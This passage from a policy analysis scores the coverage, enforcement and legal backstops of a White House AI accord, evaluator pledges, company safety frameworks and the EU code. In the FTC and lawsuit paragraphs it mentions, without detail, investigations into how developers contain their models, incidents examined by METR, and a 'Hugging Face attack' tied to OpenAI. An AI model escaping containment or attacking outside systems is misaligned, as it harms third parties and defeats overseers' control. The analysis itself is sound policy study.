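The accord covers most of the leading American developers but no developers elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The leaders of AMD and Palantir also attended without signing, but their absence from the accord matters less because AMD makes chips and Palantir sells data software. Mistral in Europe has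 not signed, nor have the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

Nvidia's signature covers the models it builds but not its main business, which is selling chips to other developers. The four layers apply only to a company's own models, so Nvidia did not promise to withhold chips from customers that have no auditor.

The commitments overlap, so a company that has not made one may have made another. This table shows which commitments some of the main developers have made.

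| Developer | White House accord | Embedded evaluators | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Refused in 2025 |
| Microsoft, Amazon | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu | No | No | No |

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" after Amodei's essay, but that isn't a commitment to admit evaluators.

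The gaps in coverage matter more when a pledge is expensive to keep. If Google hires an auditor and DeepSeek does not, Google loses very little. But if the auditor finds a flaw that would take six months to fix, Google has to consider what DeepSeek, Microsoft and others could sell in the meantime. Partial coverage is therefore a minor problem for the accord's early deadlines but a serious one for any commitment to hold back a model.

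Market share is hard to measure because some companies sell access to their models and others give them away. The accord, the frameworks and the EU code probably each cover more than half of the market but less than 90%, so they score as partial. The evaluator pledges score as absent because only two developers have made them. Those two might account for half of the market by sales, but a dangerous model could also come from a company that sells very little.

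### Laws in force and laws to come

Several laws now require some of what the companies have promised.

| Law | Status | Promises it turns into duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
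| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois law | Audits from 2028 | Have audits carried out |

The EU has the largest penalties. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The fines are for breaching the act, so a company that leaves the code is still bound by its legal duties. Meta, which refused to sign, still has to show in some other way that it manages the risks of its most capable models.

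California's law does the most to make companies' own frameworks binding. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company decides what the framework contains and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change. A company could therefore weaken a promise to pause before having to keep it, and still comply with the law by publishing the change and explaining why.

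California also requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois's law is the only one of the four in the table that would require the audit promised in the accord, and its audits start a year after the accord's first deadlines. New York's law is similar to California's. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

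A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million, enough to pay one Californian fine, about every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost $167 million, which is far more than one Californian fine but less than the maximum EU fine. A breach in California might cost more than this comparison suggests, because fines for several violations could add up and a court case would bring bad publicity.

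Unlike the threats in the economic models, these laws apply whether or not companies keep their pledges. California's law therefore gives companies no additional reason to keep the parts of the accord that go beyond it, such as the board committee, but it does give them a reason to follow their frameworks. The frameworks and the EU code count as having a regulatory backstop, while the accord and the evaluator pledges would need a separate threat of regulation to have one.

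### The threat of federal action

The federal government is the obvious source of such a threat, but it has shown little desire to regulate. The accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. On the day the companies signed it, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

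Members of Congress have tried to override state AI rules, and the White House has proposed a national policy that would do so without creating new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the proposal. If Congress adopted it, California could lose the power to make companies follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks would again be purely voluntary in the United States, though the companies would still have duties in Europe.

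Kumari reports that an executive order signed the same day as the accord called for a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. Any federal law would need to define what it covers, but a definition alone does not bind developers to anything.

The Federal Trade Commission is a more immediate concern for the companies. It is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their models and what they disclose about them. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the agency plans to demand documents and compel testimony from executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR, which investigated several of the incidents. The agency might therefore see audit findings that the companies have not published. It also has a general power to act against deceptive claims, so it could pursue a company that advertised an independent audit it never had, even though the accord is voluntary.

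But the commission cannot simply enforce the accord, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is not an ally of those who want stricter safety rules. He has called the companies' safety campaign a "moat", an attempt to keep out competitors by making compliance expensive. He could punish companies for false claims and oppose any new audit requirement without contradicting himself.

Private lawsuits add some pressure. The lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer fraud law. Like the makers of PFOA, AI companies could decide that paying for safety is cheaper than defending themselves in court. But like the state laws, lawsuits press companies to avoid harm, and would do so without the accord.

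The accord and the evaluator pledges score as partial on backstop because the threat is general and the federal government is reluctant. The December meeting counts slightly in the accord's favour, because officials who meet the companies and set dates are at least likely to notice if a company misses one.

### A first step or a substitute

Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start," and the text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to the National Law Review analysis, a law could require effective controls, independent tests and board oversight, and leave the technical details to companies and their auditors. Such a law would probably stay useful longer than one that prescribed particular safeguards, because the technology changes quickly. Meanwhile, regulators could learn from audits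 under the accord what a good audit involves and how much it costs.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for breaches. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise argues that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

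*Incumbent Advantage* raises nearly the opposite worry, that the accord will become law. The six companies would then have written rules they already met, while smaller competitors had to pay for new teams and auditors. A $10 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Desai also warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller companies. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers. California's strictest duties, for example, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

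The same post notes that the accord requires less than some of its signatories had just asked for in public. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators and slower development, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. The companies may never have wanted strict rules, or the accord may contain only what all six companies and a president opposed to regulation would sign. The evaluator pledges support the second explanation for Anthropic, which promised more on its own than it did in the group.

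Whether the accord helps or delays legislation will depend partly on how voters and politicians respond to it. It resembles the pledges that most reduced support for regulation in the survey experiments, since its demands are modest and most of the leading American companies have joined. But Congress was already deadlocked, so legislation may have had little momentum to lose. A stronger accord would have named the events that would lead to legislation, such as a missed deadline or a second attack on an outside company. The signatories wrote only that legislation might make sense at some point, so nobody is committed to proposing it after any particular failure.

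### The four commitments scored

The accord's scores reflect the dates announced in December. A company framework's score depends on its wording, so the scores in that row are for the stronger frameworks, which have thresholds and conditions for halting work.

| Commitment | Quantified target | Third-party verification | Low compliance cost | Market reward | Competitor coverage | Regulatory backstop |
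|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded evaluators | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Company safety frameworks | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Present |
| EU code, safety chapter | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present |
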